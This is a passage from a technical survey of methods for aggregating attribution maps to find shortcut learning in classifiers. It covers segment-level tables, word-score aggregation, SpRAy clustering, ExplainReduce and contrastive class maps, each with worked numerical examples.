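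| Mane | 100 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 3.05 | 3.05 |

The watermark ranks first under relative aggregation and last under absolute aggregation. Both rankings are correct, because the relative mean measures how much the watermark matters when it is present, while the absolute mean measures how much it matters for the class as a whole. The absolute mean equals the relative mean multiplied by the share of images that contain the segment, so a table with the relative mean and the image count provides both.

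Relative aggregation is better for finding rare shortcuts, but the watermark's score here is based on only five images, so one bad mask could change it a lot.

### Chihuahuas, climbers and watermarks

Hinns and Martens first tried the tables on VGG16, a standard image network, with 100 photographs each of Chihuahuas, fire engines and zebras. They discarded mislabelled and ambiguous photographs, so the results describe clear examples of each class. For Chihuahuas, parts of the face mattered most, and the eyes ranked first.

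Six saliency methods largely agreed on the Chihuahua ranking. The researchers caution that this agreement can be misleading, because all six rankings used absolute aggregation and the same masks. A part that the segmentation model often misses will rank low under all six methods, however much it matters to the classifier.

The second experiment used photographs of people performing actions. The training photographs show each action in a typical setting, such as rock walls for climbing, while the test photographs show it in other settings. Hinns and Martens trained one network on the training photographs and another, with random cropping and flipping, on a mixture that included some of the test photographs.

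The comparison of the two networks covered climbing, diving and fishing. As expected, the person mattered more to the less biased network in all three classes, and background segments such as rock, water and sea generally mattered less. But the person ranked first in only one of the six combinations of class and network, which showed that the less biased network still relied on the background. That network had both new photographs and new augmentation, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

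The third experiment is the most informative because the researchers controlled the shortcut. They trained networks to tell horses from zebras, and added a watermark to a random corner of some zebra training images. The watermarks had different text but the same colour and size. The researchers made several training sets with different proportions of watermarked zebras. They then tested each network on two copies of the test images, one without watermarks and one with a watermark on every image.

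The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence once about 15% of the zebra training images contained it. Test accuracy stayed fairly stable until the proportion passed 25%, so someone monitoring only accuracy would have noticed the problem later. As the proportion rose further, the watermark's average rank moved from about 2.3 to 1.5, and the difference in accuracy between clean and watermarked images grew from 3.6% to 50%. At that extreme, the network called every watermarked image a zebra and every other image a horse.

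These figures also show that a segment's rank is a poor measure of how much the network depends on it. The watermark already ranked near the top of twelve segments when adding it changed accuracy by only 3.6%. Its effect on accuracy then grew fourteenfold, but its rank rose by less than one place.

The test was also easier than a real search for shortcuts, because Hinns and Martens had put "watermark" on the list of names and computed the tables on images that all had a watermark. So the experiment shows that the tables can reveal a weak shortcut that is already on the list.

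### Words as named parts

Text is easier to handle because its parts already have names. "Refund" is the same word wherever it appears in a review, so no one has to draw a mask to identify it.

Language models split many words into smaller pieces called tokens, whose scores must be combined to give each word a single score. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) uses SHAP scores, which divide a prediction among the inputs, and adds up the scores of a word's tokens, which preserves their total. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) averages the token scores and leaves out punctuation. If a word's three tokens score 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, the word gets 0.6 by adding and 0.2 by averaging. A one-token word with a score of 0.4 would rank below it with adding and above it with averaging.

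The choice between relative and absolute aggregation returns when we combine a word's scores across documents. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, compared three rules, using scores from LIME. LIME scores the words of one document by fitting a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of it. The three rules are:

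- **LIME importance:** the square root of the sum of the word's absolute scores
- **Average importance:** the sum of the absolute scores divided by the number of documents where the word has a score
- **Homogeneity-weighted importance:** LIME importance multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1, which is higher when the word's importance is concentrated in fewer classes

The third rule measures concentration with entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of the word's importance that falls in each class. The weight is 1 for the word with the lowest entropy and 0 for the word with the highest.

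Suppose "the" appears in 900 reviews, half positive and half negative, with a score of 0.01 each time. "Dreadful" appears in 20 negative reviews with a score of 0.30, and "narrower" appears in one negative review with a score of 0.40.

| Word | LIME importance | Average importance | Homogeneity-weighted importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 3.00 | 0.01 | 0 |
| dreadful | 2.45 | 0.30 | 2.45 |
| narrower | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

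LIME importance puts the common word first, and average importance puts the word that appeared once first. Only the weighted rule starts with "dreadful".

To test the rules, van der Linden and colleagues deleted words from each document in the order of the global ranking and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. They used one classifier that labels sentences positive or negative and another that sorts online posts into 20 topics. LIME importance did only slightly better than deleting words at random, and no better for the first few deletions. The other two rules did much better. Average importance did slightly better than the weighted rule on sentiment, and the weighted rule did better on the 20 topics, where a word can matter for one topic and be irrelevant to the rest.

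Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, got a different result. They used Anchor, which marks a word as important if the prediction usually stays the same when that word is kept and other words change. Averaging did worst of the aggregation rules in their removal test. For genuine (non-spam) toy reviews, the top words from averaging included "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths". The square-root rule did well in the test, although its list included "it", "the" and "to".

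Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tests. Van der Linden and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked words that each document contained, so every document lost some words. Mor and colleagues deleted only the top 20 words of the whole list and left documents without those words unchanged. Deleting a list of rare words therefore has almost no effect in the second test, even if each word matters a lot in the documents that contain it. Which rule is better depends on whether we want to explain individual documents or find a short list of words that affects many of them.

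Mor and colleagues proposed a rule that corrects for how common a word is. With their settings, a word's score is twice its share of all important occurrences minus its share of all unimportant ones. A smoothing step then adjusts the scores without changing their order. For toy reviews, the rule moved "broke", "waste" and "disappointment" up the list, though the list still included "it" and "but".

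They also tested their words by adding short sentences to reviews of the opposite class. Adding "It is just a small item" reduced the classifier's accuracy by 60%, but replacing "small" with "usual" in that sentence shrank the reduction to 8%, so the word "small" itself had a large effect.

These methods can be slow. Running the standard Anchor software on 10,000 documents took Mor and colleagues almost two days. Improving the code cut this to a little over an hour, and further shortcuts increased the speed by up to 30 times. One shortcut is to accept less certainty about each word in each document, which works because many of the errors average out.

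### Language models

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a language model's parameters into subcomponents and applies the same idea to them. It sums the attributions between subcomponents over the training data, then divides each sum by how often and how strongly the source subcomponent mattered, which makes the result similar to relative aggregation. A second version ignores signs so that positive and negative attributions don't cancel.

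The parts can also be larger than words. In one example, *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) split an arithmetic prompt into three parts and removed each in turn. Removing a request to convert the units changed all five sampled answers, and removing an instruction to report a smaller number changed none. Removing the numbers needed for the calculation changed only one, because without them the model mostly guessed 1, which was also its original answer. Deleting a part can therefore understate its importance when the model's guess without it matches the original answer.

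Word scores can also reflect the attribution method instead of the model. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained text classifiers on random sequences with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. One data set consisted only of full stops and commas. For one type of classifier, gradient saliency still strongly favoured the first position, and integrated gradients favoured full stops over commas. Averaging over thousands of texts to produce a global word ranking doesn't remove a bias that is present in all of them. Running the same method on a model trained with random labels would show which words rank highly even when they don't predict the label.

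Word-level methods can still find real shortcuts. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, clustered word scores from film reviews and found a group in which the classifier relied on ratings such as "3/10". Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names as shortcuts in film reviews. They found attention heads (components that move information between words) that pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. They then identified the shortcuts by tracing those heads' effects back to the input words.

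### Who chooses the names, and what a score means

The main drawback of this approach is that someone has to name the parts. If nobody lists "watermark", its pixels are counted as "background" or not counted at all, and the table does not show what is missing.

One way around this is to have a language model suggest the names. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) does this for text classifiers, without using saliency maps. Its language model proposes patterns, such as the presence of a negative word, and writes each as a short test that a computer can run. The system keeps the patterns that are statistically associated with a label. It then rewrites texts to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning, and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

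The last step matters because a classifier may ignore a pattern that predicts the label. On a task of judging whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed that the classifier BERT used 9 of 10 candidate patterns, while RoBERTa, a similar classifier trained on the same data, used only 6. On a sentiment task, they found no pattern that the classifier used.

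Another option is to divide the image into regions without naming them. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) used square grids for faces and chest X-rays, and a standard atlas of 95 regions for brain scans. They ranked the regions within each image, then took each region's median rank across all images. They found this more informative than averaging first and then ranking.

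In one test, Achara and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair from photographs in which nearly all the blond people were women. They compared its region ranks with those of a network trained to recognise gender, and the lower part of the face stood out as a likely shortcut, without anyone having to suspect it beforehand. But a grid needs aligned images, so the method loses the main advantage of named segments. They had to crop the faces and fit the brain scans to the atlas first.

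Errors in the masks also carry over into the scores. Suppose a network ignores ink, but 20% of the pixels in the ink mask belong to the lesion and have an attribution of 0.01. The ink then gets a mean saliency of 0.002, all of it from the lesion. Pfau and colleagues judged by eye that their ink masks were as good as a person's for 95% of images, but had no hand-drawn masks to check this against. Masks can also have wrong labels, miss objects or cover a whole object instead of its parts, as Hinns and Martens note.

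Even with perfect masks, a single score is hard to interpret. As Hinns and Martens point out, a saliency of 15 for ink could be high or low, depending on the method, the data and the network. Comparing it with the score for the lesion, or with the score for ink in another network, makes it informative. For comparisons between networks, Pfau and colleagues concluded that each network's values need separate normalisation, because their unbiased and ink-only networks had similar confidence but different distributions of saliency. Within one network, it is also useful to compare the score with that of a mask of the same size and shape at a random place in the same image, which gives the score to expect if it didn't matter which part the mask covered.

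With a complete attribution method, we can also check how much of the change in class score comes from outside the named parts. If the score rose by 10 points from the baseline and the pixels inside the masks account for 3, the other 7 come from unnamed parts of the image.

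## Grouping similar maps before summarising them

Scoring named parts only works for parts that a person or model has named. Another option is to sort the maps of a class into groups that look alike and summarise each group separately, which doesn't require knowing beforehand what the groups will contain.

Grouping helps because a class average may not describe any member of the class. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) gives the example of a network that recognises ships. In some photographs the wheelhouse matters most, in others the sails or the bow. The average map is brightest at the centre of the image because ships tend to be there.

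Averaging also obscures rare strategies. Suppose a class has 1,000 photographs, 50 of them with a watermark in the same corner. The watermark's pixels have an attribution of 0.08 in those 50 and zero in the rest, while the pixels on the animal average 0.02 in both groups. The watermark then averages 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004 over the whole class, a fifth of the animal's value, but 0.08 over the 50 photographs alone, four times the animal's value.

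A map of the variance at each pixel would also pick out that corner, but it can't show which pixels matter together. For example, the maps (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) have the same mean and variance at every pixel as the maps (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). Only the first pair highlights neighbouring pixels together. We can only tell the two pairs apart by comparing whole maps.

### Spectral Relevance Analysis

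Lapuschkin and colleagues automated this comparison in a method called Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. It works as follows:

1. Compute a relevance map for every image in the class. The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink each map to a 20 × 20 grid by adding up the relevance in each cell. This speeds up the analysis and makes small shifts in position matter less. Grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.
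3. Build a graph with one point per map, and link each map to its nearest neighbours. The researchers set the number of neighbours to the logarithm of the number of maps, so about 7 for 1,000 maps.
4. Use the eigenvalues of a matrix derived from the graph to estimate how many groups there are.
5. Sort the maps into groups with a standard clustering algorithm, applied to the matrix's eigenvectors.
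6. Look at examples from each group.

The fourth step uses the graph Laplacian, *L* = *D* − *W*. *W* has a 1 for each linked pair of maps and a 0 for every other pair, and *D* has each map's number of links on its diagonal. If we give each map *i* a number *vᵢ*, then

*vᵀLv* = Σ (*vᵢ* − *vⱼ*)²

where the sum runs over all linked pairs. This is zero only if linked maps have the same number. When the graph consists of two groups with no links between them, each group can have its own number and the sum is still zero. The number of zero eigenvalues therefore equals the number of separate groups.

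Suppose we have five maps, with three linked to each other and the other two linked as a pair. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, and the two zeros mean there are two groups. Real groups are seldom completely separate. If we add a weak link of strength 0.1 between the groups, the eigenvalues become roughly 0, 0.08, 2.05, 3 and 3.07. Only one is exactly zero, but the large jump after the second, called an eigengap, still suggests two groups.

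The eigengap disappears when groups overlap too much. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrated this with four sets of random numbers centred on 2, 4, 6 and 8. With a standard deviation of 0.2 or 0.4, the gap clearly indicated four groups, but with 0.8 there was no distinct gap. A class without an eigengap may therefore still contain several overlapping strategies.

### Four ways to recognise a horse

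The researchers applied SpRAy to two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a deep network, and the other an older type based on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of small image patches. The two were almost equally good at finding horses, with average precisions of 81.6% and 80.5%.

The older classifier's horse maps fell into four groups. The relevance was on the horse and rider in one group, on wooden hurdles and other signs of a riding competition in another, and on a source tag in the remaining two. The tag, a line of small text from the website that had supplied the photographs, appeared in about a fifth of the horse photographs.

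To check that the classifier used the tag, the researchers edited the tag out of a horse photograph, and the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled the picture a horse. Removing the tag had almost no effect on the deep network.

Comparing accuracy on different kinds of photograph would have been less reliable, because it could have wrongly suggested that both classifiers used hurdles. Both found horses more often when a hurdle was present, but the deep network's relevance was on the horses themselves. Hurdles tend to appear in photographs of horses in mid-jump, seen from the front, and the network recognised those horses easily.

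Clustering the photographs instead of the maps didn't reveal the tag either. The photographs grouped by scene and colour, since a few small letters hardly affect how similar two pictures are.

Still, the horse example is a weak test of whether clustering can discover something new. The researchers already knew about the tag from inspecting maps by hand, and the older classifier's average horse map was already bright in the bottom left corner. A shortcut used in a fifth of the images can still show up in an average map if it is usually in the same place. The clusters added information about which photographs the classifier recognised by the tag and which by the hurdles.

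### The padding around aeroplanes

The same analysis found a shortcut in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand. When they compared the smallest eigenvalues for each class, aeroplanes had unusually large gaps between them. One small cluster of aeroplane maps had its relevance along the top and bottom edges of the image.

The researchers had added those edges while preparing the photographs. The network needs square inputs, so they shrank each photograph and filled the empty space by repeating its border pixels. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually produced smooth bands of blue, which the network had learned to treat as evidence for an aeroplane.

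Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this explanation by making the images square in other ways. For aeroplane photographs, every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score. Random noise, which is least like a smooth band, lowered it most, and uniform sky blue least. For photographs without aeroplanes, sky-blue padding raised the aeroplane score, while noise, mirrored image content and cropping lowered it. Uniform padding had a larger effect at the top and bottom than at the sides, which matches where the relevance was.

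This is better evidence for clustering than the horse example, because the clusters led to an unexpected hypothesis that then passed a direct test. Most of the network's relevance for aeroplanes was on the aeroplanes, so it did not depend mainly on the padding. That may be why people who looked at individual maps overlooked the padding.

Ranking classes by their eigenvalues also saves time on larger data sets. With 1,000 classes and four clusters in each, someone would have to inspect 4,000 clusters. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) noted that the original method still needs a lot of manual work at that scale. They automated more of the search and applied the extended method to ImageNet, which contains millions of photographs.

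### Brain scans without the skull

Clustering is less useful when a network uses much the same strategy for most inputs. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*. Skull-stripping is a common preparation step that removes everything except the brain from a scan. The researchers suspected that it creates an artificial outline that networks then use for diagnosis.

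They used 990 scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex, all from the public ADNI database. They made eight versions of each scan, showing either the whole head or only the brain, in shades of grey or in pure black and white at one of three brightness thresholds. The black-and-white versions preserve shapes but remove the texture of the brain tissue.

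For each version, Tinauer and colleagues trained a network 30 times, with ten different splits of the data and three sets of starting weights. All of a person's scans were in the same part of each split. They also tested the networks on scans from their own hospital's studies, with these average AUCs:

| Scan | Whole head, ADNI | Whole head, local | Skull-stripped, ADNI | Skull-stripped, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
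| Shades of grey | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Black and white, low threshold | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Black and white, high threshold | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Skull-stripping improved the results on ADNI considerably, and removing the texture afterwards made little difference. So the shape of the brain is enough for a network to reach this performance. The network trained on grey scans could still rely on something other than shape that works equally well.

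The average relevance map of the skull-stripped grey network was brightest near the edge of the brain. Its maps correlated more strongly with those of the skull-stripped black-and-white networks (0.51 to 0.58) than with those of the whole-head networks (0.08 to 0.23). But part of that difference is automatic, because skull-stripping sets the pixels outside the brain to zero, and layer-wise relevance propagation gives a pixel of zero no relevance.

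This is also less clearly a shortcut than a source tag is. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the brain's outline carries real medical information, but the outline also depends on the software and the scans. On the local data, skull-stripping gave almost no advantage (0.73 compared with 0.72), and the researchers found that the stripped brains in the two collections differed systematically in volume. But the whole-head black-and-white networks also did much worse on the local data, so skull-stripping can't be the only cause of the drop.

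Tinauer and colleagues ran SpRAy on these maps too. For the skull-stripped grey network, the clusters didn't match the division between patients and healthy people. When they clustered only the maps of healthy people whom the network had wrongly classified as patients, they found two groups, one with distinct relevance in the temporal lobes and the other with more relevance around the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled cavities. For one of the whole-head networks, a cluster of maps had unexpected relevance on the skull. These clusters are useful leads, but the main result came from the average maps and from retraining the network on altered scans.

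### A test with known shortcuts

The horse and aeroplane cases are successes that the inventors of the method chose to report, so they don't tell us how often it fails. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested it on five data sets where they knew the shortcut. The shortcuts were:

- the brightness of the background, in artificial images of small squares
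- how bold a watermark was, in photographs of smiling and unsmiling people
- gender, in photographs of people with and without blond hair
- the colour cast of two hospitals' equipment, in images of breast cancer tissue
- size, in images of ovarian follicles, where the network should have been counting layers of cells

The researchers made two 1,000-image versions of every dataset except the follicles. In each version, one or two groups that broke the usual pattern had only 10 members. For example, 490 of the 500 unsmiling people in one version had a faint watermark, and 10 had a bold one. The researchers tested whether clustering the maps within each class would separate those 10 from the rest.

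SpRAy worked almost perfectly for the artificial squares. For the unsmiling people, it put 30 photographs in the bold group, but only 6 belonged there. For the smiling people, it put 12 in the faint group, and 7 belonged there. For four of the nine versions, including both blond-hair ones, the researchers couldn't get labels good enough to use.

These results look worse for labelling images than for finding shortcuts. A random selection of 30 unsmiling people would contain 0.6 bold watermarks on average, so a group with 6 has ten times the expected number, and someone looking through it might well notice them. But Delzer and Bender needed a label for every image to correct the network, and a group that is 80% wrong is a poor source of labels.

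Some of the failures may have revealed genuine shortcuts that the researchers hadn't planted. In the tissue images, the clusters reflected a black bar that covered part of a few pictures, all from the same class. In the blond-hair images, they often reflected the colour of the background. The researchers had no labels for the bar or the background colour, so they couldn't check.

A bigger problem is that the outcome depended heavily on the user's choices. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, perhaps because the groups differed so much in size, so Delzer and Bender drew the boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots. They also had to try different layers of the network. Maps from an intermediate layer worked best for the squares, while the other data sets usually needed one of the last layers. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who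 didn't would get the same results.

They also found that clear, readable maps did not necessarily produce good clusters, and that poor-looking maps sometimes did. For clustering, maps need to be consistent within a group and different between groups, but they don't need to make sense to a person.

The test was harder than the horse example in two ways. The rare groups made up only 2% of their class, while a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag. Every face also had a watermark that varied only in boldness, while the tag was either present or absent. SpRAy therefore seems best suited to finding distinct features that appear in a sizeable minority of images, although it can sometimes find subtler ones, as in the aeroplane case.

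### One watermark, several clusters

SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, so it groups them by where the relevance is. In the horse example, images with the source tag formed two clusters, one of portrait photographs and one of landscape photographs, although the classifier used the same tag in both.

For example, suppose a watermark gives one cell of a map a value of 1 and every other cell is 0. A map with the watermark in the top left is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 away from a map with it in the bottom right, but both are only 1 away from a completely blank map. Each watermarked map is therefore closer to a map without a watermark than to the other watermarked map.

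If the watermark always falls in one of four corners, a reviewer would see four clusters with the same watermark and merge them. But if it appears in only 5% of 1,000 images, each cluster has just 12 or 13 members and is easy to miss. If the watermark can appear anywhere, it may not form a cluster at all. Averaging over named segments avoids this problem, provided that "watermark" is one of the names.

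Another solution is to cluster attributions from an inner layer of the network. Each channel in such a layer responds to some visual pattern wherever it occurs, so averaging the attributions within each channel removes information about where the pattern appeared. If one channel responds to small text, all the watermarked images will have a high score for it. Delzer and Bender tried this kind of averaging, among other options. But the network may not have a channel that responds mainly to watermarks.

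Grouping by position can also cause the opposite error, merging different features that occur in the same place. A ruler and a patch of ink at the edge of a skin photograph could produce similar maps. *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* (2020) addresses this with a method called Global Explanations for Bias Identification, which extracts features from both the photographs and the maps, joins them into one list of numbers per image, and clusters the lists. The paper applies it to skin lesions, where most photographs have the same layout, with a lesion in the middle and lighter skin around it. The important differences are therefore in colour and fine detail, which a shrunken map loses.

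The drawback of adding the photographs is that they also contain a lot that the network doesn't use. When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the aeroplane photographs without the saliency maps, they got one group of aeroplanes in the sky and another of aeroplanes on the ground. The photographs do differ in this way, but that doesn't show that the network treats them differently. The more weight the photographs have in the clustering, the more often the groups will reflect the data instead of the model.

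### How many groups?

Analysts usually choose the number of clusters by looking for an eigengap, but there may be several gaps or none. The older classifier's horse maps had gaps after both the third and the fourth eigenvalue, so three groups would have been nearly as defensible as four. Two-dimensional plots don't reliably show the number of groups either. Delzer and Bender found that UMAP, a popular plotting method, separated the groups sharply but tended to break the largest one into pieces, which someone who didn't know the right number could easily have counted as separate strategies. Another method, t-SNE, kept the largest group together but often blurred the boundaries between groups.

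Choosing too few groups is usually worse than choosing too many. If the tag and the hurdles end up in one cluster, its average has the same problem as the class average. With too many groups, a reviewer sees several similar averages and can merge them. Starting with more groups than the eigengap suggests therefore makes sense, as long as there is time to look at them all.

Many clustering algorithms return as many groups as the user asks for, even if the maps differ only by noise. One check is to split the images in half at random and cluster each half separately. A strategy the network uses should appear in both halves, unless it is very rare. Finding the same cluster twice doesn't show that its bright region affects the output, so the researchers tested this by moving the source tag and changing the padding.

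### Keeping a few explanations instead of an average

Even the average of a cluster may not match any of its members. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) instead chooses a few of the original explanations to represent the rest. It also offers a different way to decide how many representatives are enough.

It requires explanations that can make predictions. A gradient meets this condition if we add a constant, because it then gives a linear formula that approximates the model near one input. We can apply the formula to other inputs too, and measure how far its predictions are from the model's. An explanation "covers" an input if this error is below a tolerance ε. The coverage of a set of explanations *S* is the share of inputs that at least one of them covers:

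*C*(*S*, ε) = (number of inputs *x* for which some *g* in *S* has error(*g*(*x*), *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε) / *n*

Here *f* is the model and *n* is the number of inputs.

The capped lemon score from earlier is a simple example. For lemons longer than 4, the local formula is 3 + 2 × yellowness − 3 × greenness. For shorter ones, it is 1 + 2 × yellowness − 3 × greenness + 0.5 × length. These two formulas reproduce every lemon's score exactly. The average gradient gave length a slope of 0.15, but the correct slope is 0 for the longer lemons and 0.5 for the shorter ones.

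Finding the best set of a given size is too slow for large collections, so ExplainReduce builds the set one explanation at a time, always adding the one that increases coverage most. In the lemon example, with a very small tolerance, it would first pick the formula for long lemons, which make up 70% of the class, and then the formula for short ones. This shortcut always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage for a set of that size, and it came close to the best in the researchers' experiments. Other versions of the method minimise the average error, or balance error and coverage.

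Seppäläinen and colleagues tested it on twelve data sets, with explanations from several methods. In many cases, about five explanations predicted the model's output on new data as well as the full set of 500 did, and adding more brought little improvement. A practical rule is therefore to stop adding explanations when the error levels off. In one example, they reduced 500 explanations to four for a classifier that distinguishes quark jets from gluon jets in particle collisions. The four formulas agreed with what physicists know about these jets. For instance, wider jets counted as evidence for gluons.

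Matching the full set of explanations means little if the full set is poor. On a data set about adults' incomes, a single linear formula for all the data predicted the model's output on new cases better than the full sets of local explanations did, although the formula covered only about 60% of the cases. Part of the difficulty is deciding which explanation to use for a new input. The researchers chose the one that fitted the most similar training example, which is reasonable for tables with a few dozen columns. This method would probably work much less well for photographs, because similar pixels don't imply similar content.

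ExplainReduce also favours common behaviour, as an average does. An explanation for a strategy used in 5% of inputs can add at most 5 percentage points of coverage, so the method may stop before choosing it. However, we can compare each input's lowest error with ε to list the inputs that none of the chosen explanations cover. If a rare strategy is missing from the set, the inputs that depend on it should be on that list, and a reviewer can look at their maps one by one.

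## Why this class and not that one: contrasting two scores on the same input

Class averages, segment tables and clusters are usually built from maps of a single class score. Such a map can be accurate and still highlight evidence that supports several classes equally, as length did for lemons and limes in the toy classifier.

*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) gives an example with a photograph of a black-footed albatross. The network assigned a probability of 22% to albatross and 73% to northern fulmar, another seabird. The Grad-CAM maps for both classes highlighted the bird. When the researchers blurred the pixels that counted against "albatross" according to its own map, the probability of albatross fell below 5% instead of rising as expected, because the pixels left sharp supported both species but supported the fulmar more.

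### Subtracting scores or subtracting maps

A contrastive map explains the difference between two class scores for one input. For plain gradients, its value at feature *i* is

∂(*S*ᴬ − *S*ᴮ)/∂*xᵢ* = ∂*S*ᴬ/∂*xᵢ* − ∂*S*ᴮ/∂*xᵢ*

where *S*ᴬ and *S*ᴮ are the scores of classes A and B. The two sides are equal because the derivative of a difference is the difference of the derivatives. We can therefore either compute one map for the score difference or subtract two finished maps. For the fruit classifier, (2, −3, 0.5) − (−1, 3, 0.5) = (3, −6, 0), so length drops out.

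The same holds for gradient × input, and for integrated gradients if both maps use the same baseline. Wang and Wang prove this for any method that passes scores back through the network by a linear rule.

If the method is complete, the values in the contrastive map add up to the change in one class's lead over the other. In the earlier fruit example, the features' contributions to lemon's lead add up to zero, so the one-point lead comes entirely from the constant in the lemon formula.

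### Why only differences affect the decision

Adding the same number *c* to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged:

exp(*Sₖ* + *c*) / Σ exp(*Sⱼ* + *c*) = exp(*c*) exp(*Sₖ*) / (exp(*c*) Σ exp(*Sⱼ*)) = exp(*Sₖ*) / Σ exp(*Sⱼ*)

Scores of 107 and 106 give the same 73% probability of lemon as scores of 7 and 6.

The added number can also depend on the input. Suppose we raise the weight for length from 0.5 to 1.5 in both fruit formulas. Both scores rise by the fruit's length, so the classifier still gives every fruit the same probabilities. Length's contribution triples from 5 to 15 in both single-class maps, but the contrastive map stays the same. Wang and Wang use this argument to show that a single-class map can change completely without changing how a linear model classifies.

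Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, make the same argument for class activation maps. Adding the same constant to one channel's weight for every class brightens the map wherever that channel responds, and subtracting a large constant can turn the bright areas negative. To fix this, they train a second output layer that makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, and draw the maps from that layer.

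They tested it by keeping only the highlighted parts of car photographs. The average drop in the class's score shrank from 56% to 10% with Grad-CAM on the network VGG-16, but grew from 31% to 44% with plain class activation maps. A bigger concern is that the new maps explain a closely related classifier instead of the one in use, because the original layer still makes the predictions.

### Subtract first, process later

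Subtracting finished maps fails if the method has already discarded their negative values. Suppose Grad-CAM's inner layer has only two cells, with these totals for classes A and B:

| | Class A | Class B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before setting negative totals to zero | 3, −1 | 3, −4 | 0, 3 |
| After setting negative totals to zero | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

The second cell counts against both classes but more strongly against B, so it is the only cell that favours A over B. The finished maps no longer show this evidence.

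Taking absolute values before subtracting causes a similar problem. The fruit's absolute gradients are (2, 3, 0.5) for lemon and (1, 3, 0.5) for lime. Their difference is (1, 0, 0), which leaves out greenness, the feature with the largest effect on lemon's lead.

Scaling each map separately can reverse which class a cell appears to favour. If the maps for classes A and B are (4, 3) and (2, 2), both cells favour A. Dividing each map by its own maximum gives (1, 0.75) and (1, 1), and the second cell now appears to favour B.

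The solution is to subtract one class score from the other before any of these steps. For Grad-CAM, this means using the gradients of the score difference and keeping negative totals.

In *Divisive Decisions*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) apply this principle to two-class networks. Their Difference Salience map is the raw class activation map for the correct label minus the raw map for the wrong label, rescaled only after the subtraction. They tested it on networks they had deliberately trained to produce misleading maps, by rewarding the correct label's map for highlighting the edges of the image. The difference maps highlighted more plausible regions, such as the chest in an X-ray and the area around the eyes in a face.

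The argument about adding constants suggests why this works. A network can add the same edge pattern to both class maps without changing its predictions, and subtraction removes the pattern. Many of the wrong label's maps did highlight the edges too. But the evidence is a few example images, which Piland and colleagues judged by plausibility. They also trained the networks to distort only the correct label's map, so we don't know whether a network could learn to distort the difference map.

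The final rescaling sets the lowest difference to 0 and the highest to 1, so differences of −2, 0 and 6 become 0, 0.25 and 1. The middle region then gets a positive score even though it favours neither class. Showing the original differences on a colour scale centred on zero would avoid this.

Piland and colleagues also trained networks to match their difference maps to regions that people had marked as important. Compared with matching only the correct label's map, this raised the AUC for detecting synthetic faces from 0.602 to 0.651, but lowered it slightly for chest X-rays (0.866 to 0.857) and fake irises (0.786 to 0.770).

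### Choosing what to subtract

With more than two classes, there are several ways to define the alternative. Wang and Wang compare three:

- **Mean contrast** subtracts the average map of all the other classes.
- **Max contrast** subtracts the map of the highest-scoring other class.
- **Weighted contrast** subtracts a weighted average of the other classes' maps, with more weight on the more probable classes.

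For target class *t*, the weighted contrast is

*φₜ* − Σ *αₛφₛ*, with *αₛ* = *Pₛ* / (1 − *Pₜ*)

where *φₛ* is the map for class *s*, *Pₛ* is its probability, and the sum runs over every class except *t*. If the scores are 7 for lemon, 6 for lime and 4 for orange, the map for lemon subtracts 0.88 of the lime map and 0.12 of the orange map.

Mean contrast would weight lime and orange equally. On a data set of 200 bird species, it gives each of the other 199 a weight of 0.5%, and Wang and Wang found that the resulting maps looked almost the same as ordinary Grad-CAM maps. Max contrast gives the top two classes maps that are exact negatives of each other, and ignores the third class even when it is also likely.

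Weighted contrast is also easy to compute, because it is proportional to the gradient of the probability:

∂*Pₜ*/∂*x* = *Pₜ*(1 − *Pₜ*) × (∂*Sₜ*/∂*x* − Σ *αₛ* ∂*Sₛ*/∂*x*)

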